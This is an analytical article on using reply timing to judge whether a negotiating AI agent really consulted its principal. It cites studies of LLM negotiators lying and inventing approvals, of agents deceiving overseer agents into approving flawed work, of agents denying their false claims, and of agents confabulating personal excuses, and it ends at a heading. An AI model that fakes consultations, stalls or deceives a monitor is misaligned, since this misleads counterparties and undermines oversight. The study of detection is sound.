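# Timing evidence for and against an AI agent's claim to have consulted a human

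## What a claim to have consulted someone asserts, and what a clock can show

An AI agent built on a large language model can negotiate for someone by reading the other side's offers and writing the replies. Many of these agents lack the authority to close a deal alone, so they may tell the other side that they have to ask first. Suppose a seller offers a used machine for $62,000 at 14:00. At 14:01 the buyer's agent answers, "let me check with my client." At 14:20 it writes that the client will pay $58,000 and no more. The seller wants to know whether a person really set that limit in the meantime, because a limit the client has just confirmed leaves little room to haggle, while a figure the agent picked may leave plenty. The seller can judge this only from the text of the agent's two messages and their arrival times.

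An agent's principal is the person or organisation it negotiates for. The counterparty, here the seller, is the side that receives the agent's messages. Consultation means that the agent asks the principal a question after an offer arrives, and that the principal reads and answers it before the agent replies. An agent that claims to have consulted someone asserts that all these events happened, and in that order. Timing evidence bears most directly on the order.

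*GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025) describes how a real consultation could run inside a company. It proposes a design for agents that screen and bargain with suppliers or job candidates, but reports no experiments. In the hiring example, a manager lets the agent discuss salaries between $80,000 and $100,000, and a candidate asks for $105,000. The agent may neither accept nor refuse, so the software records the event, notifies the manager and pauses the talks. The manager receives a summary with three options (counter at $100,000, seek a bigger budget, or give up on the candidate), and the agent goes back with the manager's choice. Below $100,000 the agent has standing authority, meaning permission given in advance, so it can answer at once.

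Agents sometimes stop to ask their user a question when the answer looks obvious. In a transcript from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), two agents are dividing food, water and firewood. At turn 20, the other agent has agreed to the terms one agent just proposed, but the agent that proposed them still asks its user whether to accept or hold out for more firewood.

### Five things that may lie behind the answer

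In a simple case of real consultation, the buyer's agent forwards the $62,000 offer, the client reads it, thinks, and writes back "58 at most", and the agent passes that on.

An agent can also claim to have consulted its principal without pausing first, which we call invented consultation with no wait. A few seconds after the offer, it writes "I've checked with my client and $58,000 is the limit" as part of a single uninterrupted reply. This can happen without anyone having planned it. An agent that runs only when it receives a message, with no tool for waiting and no way to contact its principal, can still write what a human buyer would write at this point.

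A simulated pause is a delay that an agent presents as time spent consulting a human, although it didn't consult one. For example, the agent or the company that built it might set a timer so that the holding message goes out at 14:01 and the answer at 14:20, even though the answer was ready at 14:01.

Stalling means delaying to gain an advantage, so both a simulated pause and a delay that includes a real consultation can be stalling. If the client answers at 14:04 and the agent withholds the answer for sixteen minutes, hoping to make the seller nervous, then "I checked with my client" is true and only the length of the wait is misleading.

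Approval given without reading is the hardest case for any test. A client might tap "approve" on a phone notification without opening the message. A human acted, and any log will show an approval, but the client wasn't consulted, because they never read the question. The agent may have no way of knowing this and may report the approval in good faith.

The agent's exact wording matters when it has standing authority. If the client said last week that $58,000 was the ceiling, the agent can truthfully write "my client won't go above $58,000" one second after the offer. "I have just asked my client" would be false, even though the limit and the agent's authority are genuine. If the seller could prove that nobody had time to answer, that would show that the claim to have just asked was false, but not that the limit was a bluff or that the agent lacked the power to agree to $58,000.

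### What the delay consists of

The consultation delay is the time between the counterparty's offer and the reply that supposedly follows consultation. In the example, it is twenty minutes. The table breaks down those twenty minutes for a real consultation and for a simulated pause. The figures are made up for illustration.

| Part of the delay | Real consultation | Simulated pause |
|---|---|---|
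| Network, both directions | 1 s | 1 s |
| Agent reads the offer and decides what to do | 50 s | 50 s |
| Question travels to the client | 4 s | none |
| Client notices it | 13 min | none |
| Client reads it | 1 min | none |
| Client decides | 4 min | none |
| Client answers | 20 s | none |
| Timer runs | none | 18 min 24 s |
| Agent writes its reply | 45 s | 45 s |
| Total | 20 min | 20 min |

The seller sees the bottom row. Most of the genuine wait is the time before the client notices the question, which depends little on the offer and a lot on whether the client is holding a phone or sitting in a meeting. Zhao and Li imagine a procurement team with twenty negotiations running in parallel, where a question may also have to wait behind others. If a client approves blindly, without reading or deciding, the total falls from twenty minutes to fifteen, which no seller could distinguish from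 a quick but honest answer.

It is easy to underestimate how long an agent takes to compute a reply. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes AI helpers for a bargaining game with 60-second turns. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 10.55 seconds of computing time to respond, and the more powerful Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than 40, which was too slow for the game. Other models on other hardware will be faster or slower, but a counterparty who thinks a 40-second gap means a person is considering the offer might only be waiting for a model to finish.

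The holding message arrived about a minute after the offer, presumably with no human involved, so it gives the seller a rough idea of how long the agent needs to produce a message. The seller can't tell how the remaining nineteen minutes were spent. A delay can still be too short for a consultation to have taken place, since a person needs some minimum time to notice a message, read it, decide and answer.

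### Who can see more than the counterparty

A company that hosts the agent or carries its messages may know whether the software sent anything to the client between 14:01 and 14:20, when an answer came back, or whether a timer ran and nothing else happened. In Zhao and Li's proposed design, the software logs every action with a timestamp and a reason, and also logs the human's corrections and their times. Anyone with such a log can check whether a question went out after the offer and an answer came back before the reply.

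That would distinguish most of the five cases. An invented consultation leaves no outgoing question, and if the agent stalled, the client's answer arrives at 14:04 and the agent's reply goes out at 14:20. Blind approval is harder to detect, but the insider still has better timings than the seller. If the client approved a three-page question two seconds after it reached the phone, the gap suggests the client didn't read it, which the seller couldn't infer from the twenty-minute total.

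The principal knows whether a question arrived, but may not know that the agent told the seller it had asked. The principal and the seller could settle the matter by talking to each other, but they are on opposite sides of a deal and communicate through the agent, and the principal has little reason to contradict a bluff that is saving them $4,000. The hosting company may also be unwilling to show its logs to the seller. The seller may therefore have no better evidence than the timing of the agent's replies.

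### Whether agents invent approvals

Language models do make things up when they negotiate. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. A team based mainly at Yale adapted this benchmark from business-school negotiation exercises. Thirteen models, all from 2025, bargained with one another for up to six rounds over a job offer, a licence for an invention or a contractor's price. In each scenario, every model met every other model six times in each role. Each side had private instructions specifying what each outcome was worth to it and what it would get by walking away.

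GPT-5, itself one of the thirteen, then judged the transcripts, counting the lies in each. It saw both sides' private instructions but not the models' names. A negotiator could lie by misstating its own limits and alternatives, misstating the rules of the exercise, or inventing people, authority or approvals as leverage. The judge's instructions give an invented remark from a boss and an invented demand from the legal department as examples of the last kind. A negotiator could communicate only with its opponent during the exercise, so a claim to have just asked a superior could not have been true.

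The table shows how many lies the judge found per hundred messages for models working without the extra planning software the team also tested.

| Model | All three scenarios | Price only | Several issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 24 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 50 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 29 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 11 | 21 | 7 |

These rates combine all kinds of lie, and Zhu and colleagues give no separate rate for invented approvals, so their figures don't show how often models invented one or which models did it most. The counts are also fairly rough. On 96 transcripts, the judge's counts correlated at 0.755 with the average of two human annotators' counts, and the two annotators' counts correlated with each other at 0.64.

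Several models lied much more when price was the only issue, though Gemini 3 Pro lied less. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiators who have only price to discuss rely on claims that nobody can check, such as those about costs, urgency or rival quotes. A claim to have consulted an absent client is of the same kind. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some of the models it tested fabricated claims about their alternatives to the deal, which the other side cannot check either.

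False claims can also persuade, at least when the target is another language model. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Cooperative AI Foundation and several partner institutions, tested this by instructing one agent to deceive another. In three settings, an overseer agent had to approve or reject a data-protection proposal, a piece of code or a research report, each with a flaw that justified rejection. The instruction to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points on average. Some of that increase may be due to persistence, because the deceiving agent could try again after a rejection and the agent in the comparison runs could not.

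Their scheduling setting is closer to the case of the buyer's agent, since two agents negotiated a meeting time for their respective users. Agents instructed to deceive won their preferred slot in 69.7% of runs, against 2.7% for agents instructed to negotiate fairly. The deceivers' average score rose by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents instructed to persuade won the slot in 36.3% of runs and failed to reach a deal almost as often, while the deceivers failed to reach one in 13.4% of runs.

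The researchers ordered this deception, so the results measure what a false claim can achieve once an agent makes it, not how often an agent would make one unasked. They also cover false claims in general rather than claims of consultation in particular. One side result suggests that pressure to win can by itself lead agents to make false claims often. Agents told to persuade but forbidden to fabricate still made a false claim in 57% of their oversight transcripts, against 3.5% in the comparison runs.

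A counterparty also can't rely on the agent to admit a false claim when asked. After each run, Smith and colleagues asked the deceiving agent whether it had said anything it believed to be false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged its false claims 18% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100% of the time. An agent's own account of whether it consulted anyone may be very reliable or very unreliable, depending on the model, and the counterparty often won't know which model it is dealing with.

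### When a delay counts as evidence

A delay is evidence of invention only so far as invented consultations produce it more often than real ones do. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the agent invented the consultation) ÷ P(observation, if the consultation was real)

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the agent invented the consultation, a ratio below 1 is evidence that the consultation was real, and a ratio of 1 is evidence for neither. Suppose that 10% of real consultations bring an answer between 15 and 25 minutes after the offer, and that 20% of simulated pauses end in that window, perhaps because developers like round numbers near twenty minutes. If every invented consultation involves a simulated pause, the seller's twenty-minute wait has a ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2, which means the wait is twice as probable if the consultation was invented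 as it is if the consultation was real.

Now suppose that agents pause in only half of invented consultations and claim approval immediately in the other half. The immediate claims never fall in the 15-to-25-minute window, so only 10 in 100 invented consultations do, and the ratio drops to 0.10 ÷ 0.10 = 1. The same wait is no longer evidence, although nothing about this agent or this client has changed. To use the ratio, a seller therefore has to know how agents usually fake a consultation as well as how long clients usually take. An agent that copies human delays well will push the ratio back towards 1, and how much a ratio of 2 should change the seller's mind depends on how common invented consultations are.

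All the percentages in this example are invented, because there seem to be no measured ones. No published study appears to have tested whether timing can expose an agent's false claim to have consulted its principal, though one may exist under another description. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) comes closest. It studies Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. The software wakes each agent on a cycle of four hours or more, so an agent acting on its own should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who steps in should disturb the pattern. The study measures evenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean, and treats a value below 0.5 as consistent with an agent running on its own schedule.

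That test uses timing to look for a human behind an agent, which is close to what the seller wants to do. But it needs a long series of posts from each agent, and the seller has only one delay or a handful. A Moltbook agent also posts on a schedule, whereas the seller is timing a reply to an offer, and that reply is supposed to depend on what the offer said. Any estimate of how real and invented consultations differ in timing has to draw on settings like this one, or on email and bargaining experiments, where researchers were studying other questions.

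## Replies too fast for a person to have been asked

A very short delay can count against an agent even without statistics on how agents usually bluff. Suppose the buyer's agent receives the $62,000 offer and three seconds later writes, "I've just checked with my client, and $58,000 is the limit." Hardly any real consultation is finished within three seconds, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is close to zero. The ratio is then very large even if only a few of the agents that invent consultations reply that quickly.

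The argument runs like this:

1. Consultation takes a person some minimum time, because they have to notice the question, read it, decide and answer.
2. The agent replied sooner than that after the offer.
3. Therefore the agent did not consult its principal after the offer arrived.

The seller can check the second premise by using one clock to time the gap between sending the offer and receiving the reply. Network delays and the agent's computing time only lengthen this gap, so it is the most time a person could have had. The seller is safer comparing the whole gap with the minimum than subtracting the computing time first, because an agent can forward an offer at once and draft most of its reply while the client is still looking at it. If the gap is 40 seconds and the agent spends 10 of them computing, the client could still have had more than 30 seconds.

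### How short a consultation can be

The minimum time depends mainly on how much the client has to read. Suppose the seller's counteroffer is 300 words long and the client silently reads 240 words a minute, a plausible pace for an adult reading plain prose. Reading it takes 300 ÷ 240 = 1.25 minutes, or 75 seconds, before the client decides anything. The table adds low guesses for the other steps and compares this client with one who sees only a 20-word summary and a button. The reading speed is also an assumption, and none of these figures comes from an experiment on consultation.

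| Step | Whole counteroffer, typed answer | 20-word summary, one tap |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the question | 5 s | 1 s |
| Read it | 75 s | 5 s |
| Decide | 5 s | 1 s |
| Answer | 5 s | 1 s |
| Total | 90 s | 8 s |

People usually take much longer than either total, but a minimum has to allow for the quickest client the seller might be dealing with.

The first total is eleven times the second, and the seller doesn't know which applies. It knows it wrote 300 words, but the agent may have shortened them to "Seller wants $62,000. Counter at $58,000?" In Zhao and Li's design, too, the manager gets a summary and a few options rather than the full exchange. Even a client who receives the whole message can skip to the price.

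A reply after 30 seconds is therefore compatible with a real consultation about the price, but hard to reconcile with "my client has read your whole proposal", because reading it takes 75 seconds. The minimum response time depends on the length of the offer and on what the agent says the client did. A reply after two or three seconds hardly leaves time for the client even to tap on a summary.

### Speed on a decoy server

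Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used the same premise to look for language-model agents among hackers. They ran honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable decoy servers that log what attackers do, and planted text on them that asked any language model reading it to type a made-up command. An ordinary attack program wouldn't understand the request, and a person could follow it but not instantly, so an attacker that obeyed quickly was probably a language-model agent.

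Reworr and Volkov first timed their own agents, built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. These typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed "several seconds" to read, think and type. The human figure is rough, because the researchers don't say how many people they tested or how much the times varied, but it fits the eight seconds in the table. When the servers went online, most of the ordinary bots also answered in under 1.7 seconds. Speed could help tell people from machines, but the researchers needed the planted request to tell agents from simpler programs. In about three months they logged 8,130,731 attempts and found eight possible agents.

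The seller already knows that software is writing the messages, but can still use the idea that a person can't read a message and answer it within two seconds. A consulted client has to read the question and answer it, and the agent also has to pass the question on and report the answer.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence for a human than a fast reply is against one. In one session the attacker obeyed the planted request but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought a person was more likely but conceded it could have been a slow agent. Some agents, such as the Gemini bargaining helpers, are that slow.

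### Why an unprepared agent claims too much too soon

Agents are most likely to fail this test when their builder has given them no clock, no way to wait and no channel to their principal. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nothing in that process measures elapsed time. If "I've checked with my client" is a likely next sentence in a negotiation, the model can write it in the reply it is already composing, with no pause in which anyone could have asked the client.

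Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) contains a similar slip. In December 2025, the company had agents built on its Claude models trade employees' belongings on the office messaging system. Software picked agents at random to take the next turn. One agent, resuming a conversation about a day out with a colleague's dog after a real gap, explained its silence by writing that "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic calls details in this exchange confabulated, and suspects that Claude was playing a human chatting online rather than acting as an AI agent. An agent that invents a house move to explain a gap could presumably also invent a phone call to a client.

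The evidence on how models handle time in a negotiation is better. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) had pairs of agents bargain over a job offer, one as hiring manager and the other as candidate. The issues included salary, signing bonus, holiday and start date, and each agent had a private table of what every option was worth to it. Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to reach a deal.

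Each message used up time according to its length, at 150 words a minute, which is a rate for speech rather than silent reading. At that rate, an agent would need two minutes to read the seller's 300-word counteroffer to its client over the phone. The agents had no clock. In one condition, they learned only the total time, at the start. In the other, every incoming message also included the number of seconds left.

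With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, pairs of agents closed 12 of 300 deals (4%) without the countdown and 97 of 300 (32%) with it. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but Sehgal and colleagues found that the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher with the countdown, after adjusting for the deadline and the value of the offer. When they replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages, the same model closed between 98% and 100% of deals, so it could evidently bargain well enough under a limit it could count in the text.

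The model may still have had a rough idea of how much time had passed and failed to act on it. In another variant, each message included a reminder to act urgently but no number, and pairs closed even more deals than with the countdown. In May 2026 the researchers told the agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. The table gives the percentage of deals closed in that batch.

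| Condition | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time only | 43.3 | 1.7 | 16.3 |
| Told to estimate the time | 55.7 | 35.7 | 14.3 |
| Shown the seconds left | 70.3 | 23.7 | 35.3 |

Simply telling the three models to keep track of time helped one a lot and another somewhat, while the third did slightly worse. All the models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The study had no human comparison group, so we can't say how well people would have done with only the total.

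The study did not measure false claims of consultation. Its agents had nobody to consult and no reason to say that they had, and the researchers counted deals rather than statements about time. The results make it plausible that an agent without a clock would not notice that its "I've just checked" arrives three seconds after the offer. They don't show how often an agent would write such a sentence, or whether it would hold back if the software showed it the time of each message. The test will mainly catch unprepared agents, because the software can easily supply the time and a builder can get past the test by adding even a short delay.

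### Claims refused in 1.2 seconds

Speed can also be evidence that a person signed a decision without considering it. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. Software called PxDx compared the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the refusal. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica later reported that the average came from spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked.

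At 240 words a minute, a person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim could still include some careful reviews among thousands of quick signatures, but there wasn't time for many. At that average, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent all those hours on ten-minute reviews, they would have covered 600 claims, or 0.2% of the total. One former doctor described signing claims in batches, about 50 in ten seconds.

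The number of claims alone leads to a similar conclusion. According to ProPublica, one medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even working 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, the director would have had less than ten seconds per claim. A company that hosts many agents could do the same calculation for a manager who had supposedly answered thousands of their questions in a week.

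Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release of 27 July 2023, Cigna (2023) complained of misrepresentations in the media and described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors.

Cigna makes eight points in a longer reply, including that the software only matches codes and uses no artificial intelligence, that it covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it checks go through automatically, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. Neither this reply nor the four objections Cigna sent ProPublica after the first article mention the 1.2 seconds. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph of the patients' complaint that contains the figure, but gave no figure of its own.

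In the lawsuit this filing belongs to, a court accepted this kind of reasoning from speed, at least provisionally. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so it did not find that the doctors took 1.2 seconds. On that assumption, the judge reasoned that doctors who spend so little time on each request can't even oversee the software. Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge held that Cigna couldn't keep that promise by letting software decide while a medical director "pushes the button".

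In the same order, three of the six patients lost their complaints about PxDx because they had only suspicion to set against Cigna's records. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for these patients' claims. The lawsuit was still going in late 2026, when Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs had asked to represent a class of 3 million people.

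The patients could not have timed the doctors, because they received a letter with a doctor's signature and a date that did not show how long the doctor had looked at the claim. One patient, himself a physician, became suspicious because the wording was so vague. In the buyer's case, the equivalent of the 1.2 seconds is the time between the question reaching the client's phone and the client's tap, which the seller can't see either. The Cigna case therefore supports the use of timing by insiders more than by counterparties.

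### Clients who can answer in seconds

A client may already be watching the negotiation on their screen and see the seller's $62,000 price when the agent does. If they expected a figure like that and have already made up their mind, they could tap "no, 58" and the agent could pass it on, all in less than ten seconds. "I've just checked with my client" would then be true. This shortens the minimum time for a real consultation, but not to zero, because even an attentive client has to see the number and react. A seller should take this possibility seriously if the answer comes after twenty seconds, but it is hardly worth considering after one second.

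One-tap approvals are harder to judge. A tap can be a real decision if the client has seen enough to make one. A client who has been thinking about a machine for a month may need only the price, and can decide in a couple of seconds. But if the offer is a ten-clause contract, the prompt "Accept the seller's terms?" leaves out nearly everything the client would be accepting. ProPublica's sources likewise said that Cigna's doctors signed without seeing the patient's records, so more time on the same screen might not have helped much. The seller can't see what the client saw, so it should be more suspicious of a quick answer on a complicated offer than of an equally quick answer on price.

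An organisation's agent might check with software instead of a person. Suppose a company keeps its price limits in an approval system, and its agent queries that system and gets a yes in half a second. "The company has approved this" is then true in a sense, and the company may well honour the deal. But "my manager has approved this" would be false, because no person considered the offer. The approval system is in effect a form of standing authority, since somebody set its limits before the offer arrived.

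### Answers that were ready before the offer

Showing that a reply came too fast for the agent to have asked its client is less useful if the client gave instructions in advance. The client might have said that morning, "If they come back at 62, tell them 58 and not a dollar more," which would let the agent answer within a second. "I've just put this to my client" would then be false, but "I've checked with my client" is more ambiguous because it doesn't say when. A seller who treats it as a claim of fresh consultation may be accusing the agent of something it didn't say.

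Standing authority is the more general case, since the client needn't have foreseen the particular offer. Project Deal shows how much business agents can do this way. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Each employee had a budget of $100. After the interviews, no human intervened, and the agents did not ask for approval, even before closing a deal.

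They ran the market four times in parallel, and the employees honoured the deals from one of those runs. In that run the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to swap the goods. Had any of the agents claimed to have just asked its human, the claim would have been false, however long the agent had taken to reply. The agents could still make deals, because the employees had agreed in advance to let them. (Anthropic adds that this isn't how it thinks agents should work in the real world.)

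An agent that replies too fast to have consulted a person can still be truthful if it words its claim correctly. One agent bid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that "my human told me I could buy one thing under $5" as a gift to itself. Its owner, Mikaela, had told it to buy itself a present. The agent was reporting that earlier instruction and didn't suggest that she had seen the ping-pong balls.

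Consulting the human again can still matter when an agent has genuine authority. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, which Anthropic admits a human probably wouldn't have done. The agent had the authority to buy it, but asking him first would presumably have stopped the purchase. So even if a deal is valid, a counterparty who learns that nobody was asked has learned something about it, in this case that the buyer might have wanted to cancel.

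The three-second reply gives the seller of the used machine strong evidence that "I've just checked with my client" is false. It doesn't show how much the client has authorised, which could be $58,000 or $61,000. But the seller can reasonably ask the agent to put the $62,000 to the client now, because the client almost certainly hasn't seen it yet.

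## How long people take to answer, and at what hours

Suppose the agent does ask its client about the $62,000, and the seller then hears nothing for three hours. Although a reply can come too soon for anyone to have read the question, a long delay never rules out a human answer, because a person can always reply the next day. To judge a long silence, the seller needs to know how long people usually take to reply to messages. Nobody appears to have published reply times for questions that agents send to their principals, and the nearest large body of evidence is about email between people.

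### Reply times on Yahoo Mail

Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, studied 2 million Yahoo Mail users, who sent and received 16 billion emails over several months. They timed replies in a smaller set of 187 million emails exchanged by 1.3 million pairs of these users. Each member of a pair had replied to the other at least five times, so the addresses very probably belonged to people rather than to advertisers or automatic senders.

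| Time since the message | Replies sent by then |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 33.5% |
| 47 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours 44 minutes | 66.6% |
| 24 hours | more than 90% |

The most common reply time was two minutes. The buyer's agent came back after twenty minutes, which is faster than most of these replies. A three-hour wait wouldn't have been unusual either, since a third of the replies took longer than 2 hours 44 minutes.

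The mean reply time was 1,157 minutes (more than 19 hours), about 25 times the median of 47 minutes. A small number of extremely late replies pull the mean up, so it is a poor guide to what a sender should expect. Fewer than one in ten replies took longer than a day, but the figures above imply that these took more than five days on average and account for over half of the total waiting time.

Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. Very long waits are rare, but much more common than in an exponential distribution, where an unanswered message is equally likely to be answered in any given minute, however long it has already waited. If half of the messages in an exponential distribution were answered within 47 minutes, half of the rest would be answered in the next 47, and so on. A day contains about 31 such periods, so fewer than one message in a billion would still be waiting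 after 24 hours.

The longer a silence has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. Going by the Yahoo figures, the chance that an answer will take more than a day is below 10% when the seller sends its offer. If no answer has arrived after 2 hours 44 minutes, that chance may be as high as 30%.

Kooti and colleagues found that people answered email more slowly at weekends, and that emails arriving at night waited much longer than those arriving in working hours. The median reply time was 28 minutes from phones, 57 from tablets and 62 from desktop computers. On busy days people sent more replies, and sent them faster and kept them shorter, but the share of email they answered fell from about 25% on quiet days to less than 5% on days when around 100 emails arrived. If clients treat their agents' questions the same way, a client with many negotiations running would leave a larger share of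 the questions unanswered rather than answer all of them late.

These breakdowns are more useful for comparisons than for exact figures. For instance, the median reply time was 24 minutes for men and 28 for women, but the overall median was 47, so the three figures can't all describe the same set of replies.

### Two explanations for the long waits

Researchers have argued since 2005 about what causes long waits for replies, and the cause affects what a seller can infer from a client's silence. If people put off what matters least to them, three hours without an answer suggests that the client isn't very keen on the machine. If the long waits come from nights, weekends and meals, the client may just have been away from the phone.

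*The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Barabási, 2005) explains the long waits by how people choose what to do next. In its model, a person keeps a short list of tasks, each with a random priority between 0 and 1. The person does the task with the highest priority, then replaces it with a new one, also given a random priority. Suppose the client's list contains the agent's question at 0.2 and a phone call at 0.9. The client makes the call, then does a new task that arrives at 0.6. The question waits until a new task ranks below 0.2, which might happen straight away or only after a long run of more urgent tasks. If the question had ranked at 0.95, the client would have answered it first.

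In Barabási's simulations, waits followed a power law with exponent 1 even when the list held only two tasks. Under this law, the probability of a wait is inversely proportional to its length, so as many tasks wait between 100 and 1,000 minutes as between 10 and 100. When the simulated person picked tasks at random, the waits were exponential and very long ones were very rare. Barabási then examined email records from a university and showed that, for one user, both the gaps between sent emails and the reply times were close to the power law.

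Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral (2005), in *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, reanalysed the same records and disagreed. That user seemed to answer most often in less than five seconds, too fast for a person to read an email and reply. They also found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the waits form a bell curve, fitted the data far better. A log-normal distribution can also have a long tail, but unlike a power law it has a typical value. They further objected that in the version of the model meant to match people best, the simulated person deals with 99.9% of tasks immediately, while a few tasks of very low priority stay on the list.

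Barabási, Goh and Vazquez (2005) replied in *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"* that the shortest intervals do not affect the tail. The university's server had created some of them by splitting emails with many recipients into batches. They accepted that a log-normal curve might fit some users equally well, but objected that their critics had proposed no mechanism that would produce one. They also argued that the clock should start when a person first sees a message. If an email arrives at 9:00 and the recipient first checks her inbox at 11:56 and replies at once, the email has spent almost no time on her list of priorities. When they estimated waits this way, many replies were immediate, as the model predicts.

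The critics replied in a longer paper that the records don't show when anyone first saw an email. Barabási's group had used the time of the recipient's next outgoing message as a stand-in. Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral also pointed out in *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* that the records don't show whether an email is a reply. If someone emails a colleague about a new subject three days after hearing from them, both sides' analyses count it as a reply that took three days.

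With that reservation, Stouffer and colleagues found that the waits clustered at about an hour and about two days. To find the shortest possible reply time, two of them answered about twenty emails with the single word "yes", without reading them, and put the minimum at six seconds. That is close to the eight seconds assumed earlier for a client who reads a short summary and taps a button.

*A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication* (Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues, 2009), a later paper by the same group, explains the timing of emails without assuming that people rank anything. In its model, people start email sessions at random moments, with a probability that depends on the hour and the weekday, and tend to send several emails in quick succession once they have started. A client might send five messages in ten minutes after breakfast and then none until the afternoon.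 These bursts account for the short gaps between emails, and nights and weekends account for many of the long ones.

Malmgren and colleagues tested their model on 394 accounts from the university records. At the 5% threshold, the test rejected their model for only one account, but rejected a power law with a cut-off for 344. The power law predicted too few gaps of between 16 and 32 hours, which would be expected if people send emails at similar times on successive days. The comparison probably overstates their model's advantage a little. Even a correct model should fail about 20 of 394 such tests by chance, so a single failure suggests that the test was too easy to pass for a model they had fitted closely to each account. They tested only the gaps between sent emails, not the reply times that the seller cares about.

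Reply times also show some evidence of a daily cycle. In *Probing human response times*, Johansen noticed a bump at about 10 to 16 hours in replies from the same university. He attributed it to messages that people send just before leaving work and recipients answer the next day.

### Why neither explanation is enough alone

In *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication*, Jo, Karsai and colleagues (2011) used records of 322 million calls by 5.2 million people to test how much of the unevenness in call timing comes from daily and weekly cycles. They stretched the busy hours and compressed the quiet ones until every hour of the week had the same average activity. They then measured burstiness, a score that is 0 for events that occur randomly at a constant average rate and approaches 1 for extremely uneven ones. For one user with 200 calls, removing the weekly cycle lowered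 the score only from 0.202 to 0.174. For the most active user whose figures they give, with 3,197 calls, it fell from 0.469 to 0.254.

So cycles explain part of the pattern, and for some people nearly half of it. The review *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) likewise concludes that they can't be the only cause. In *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller role for the daily cycle. Counting only daytime hours left the burstiness of 6.6 million volunteering records from Shenzhen essentially unchanged. These results are evidence against cycles as the only cause, but not against Malmgren's model, which also includes bursts that would remain after Jo's correction.

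Formentin, Lovison and colleagues (2013), in *Hidden scaling patterns and universality in written communication*, combined the two ideas. They counted how many other messages a person sends before answering a given one. By this measure, replies by letter, email and text message all followed similar power laws, and a model in which people answer from a priority list reproduced them well. They then converted the counts to ordinary time by adding the gaps between each person's messages. On this account, priorities determine how many other messages a person sends before answering a question, and habits and sleep determine how long that takes. A client might send four other messages before answering the agent, which could take twenty minutes on a busy afternoon, or ten hours if the client goes to bed after the second.

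The debate is unresolved, and the 2024 review *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* still presents both models. Much of the debate rests on a single set of records, covering 3,188 accounts at one university for 83 days. The seller doesn't need to know which model gives the exact curve, because under both models real people sometimes take hours or days to answer. But it should be careful about guessing the client's motives, since a silence may reflect low interest, a night's sleep or both.

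### What three hours of silence is worth

In the Yahoo data, about a third of real replies took longer than 2 hours 44 minutes. Even if every agent that invents a consultation waited at least that long, such a wait would be only about three times (1 ÷ 0.334) as probable under an invented consultation as under a real one. If only 10% of invented consultations involved such a wait, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the likelihood ratio would be 0.10 ÷ 0.334, or about 0.3, which favours a real consultation by roughly three to one. The upper limit of three assumes that clients are about as slow to reply as people answering email.

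A long wait rules out the possibility that the agent invented the consultation and continued immediately, but the agent could still have simulated a pause or stalled, since either can last three hours as easily as twenty minutes.

Kooti and colleagues found that replies tend to get faster as an exchange goes on, but that the last reply is much slower than the ones before it. They suggest that a long delay could signal the end of a conversation. A seller who waits three hours for a reply after a series of quick ones might therefore worry more that the client is losing interest than that the agent didn't ask anyone.

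### Answers in the middle of the night

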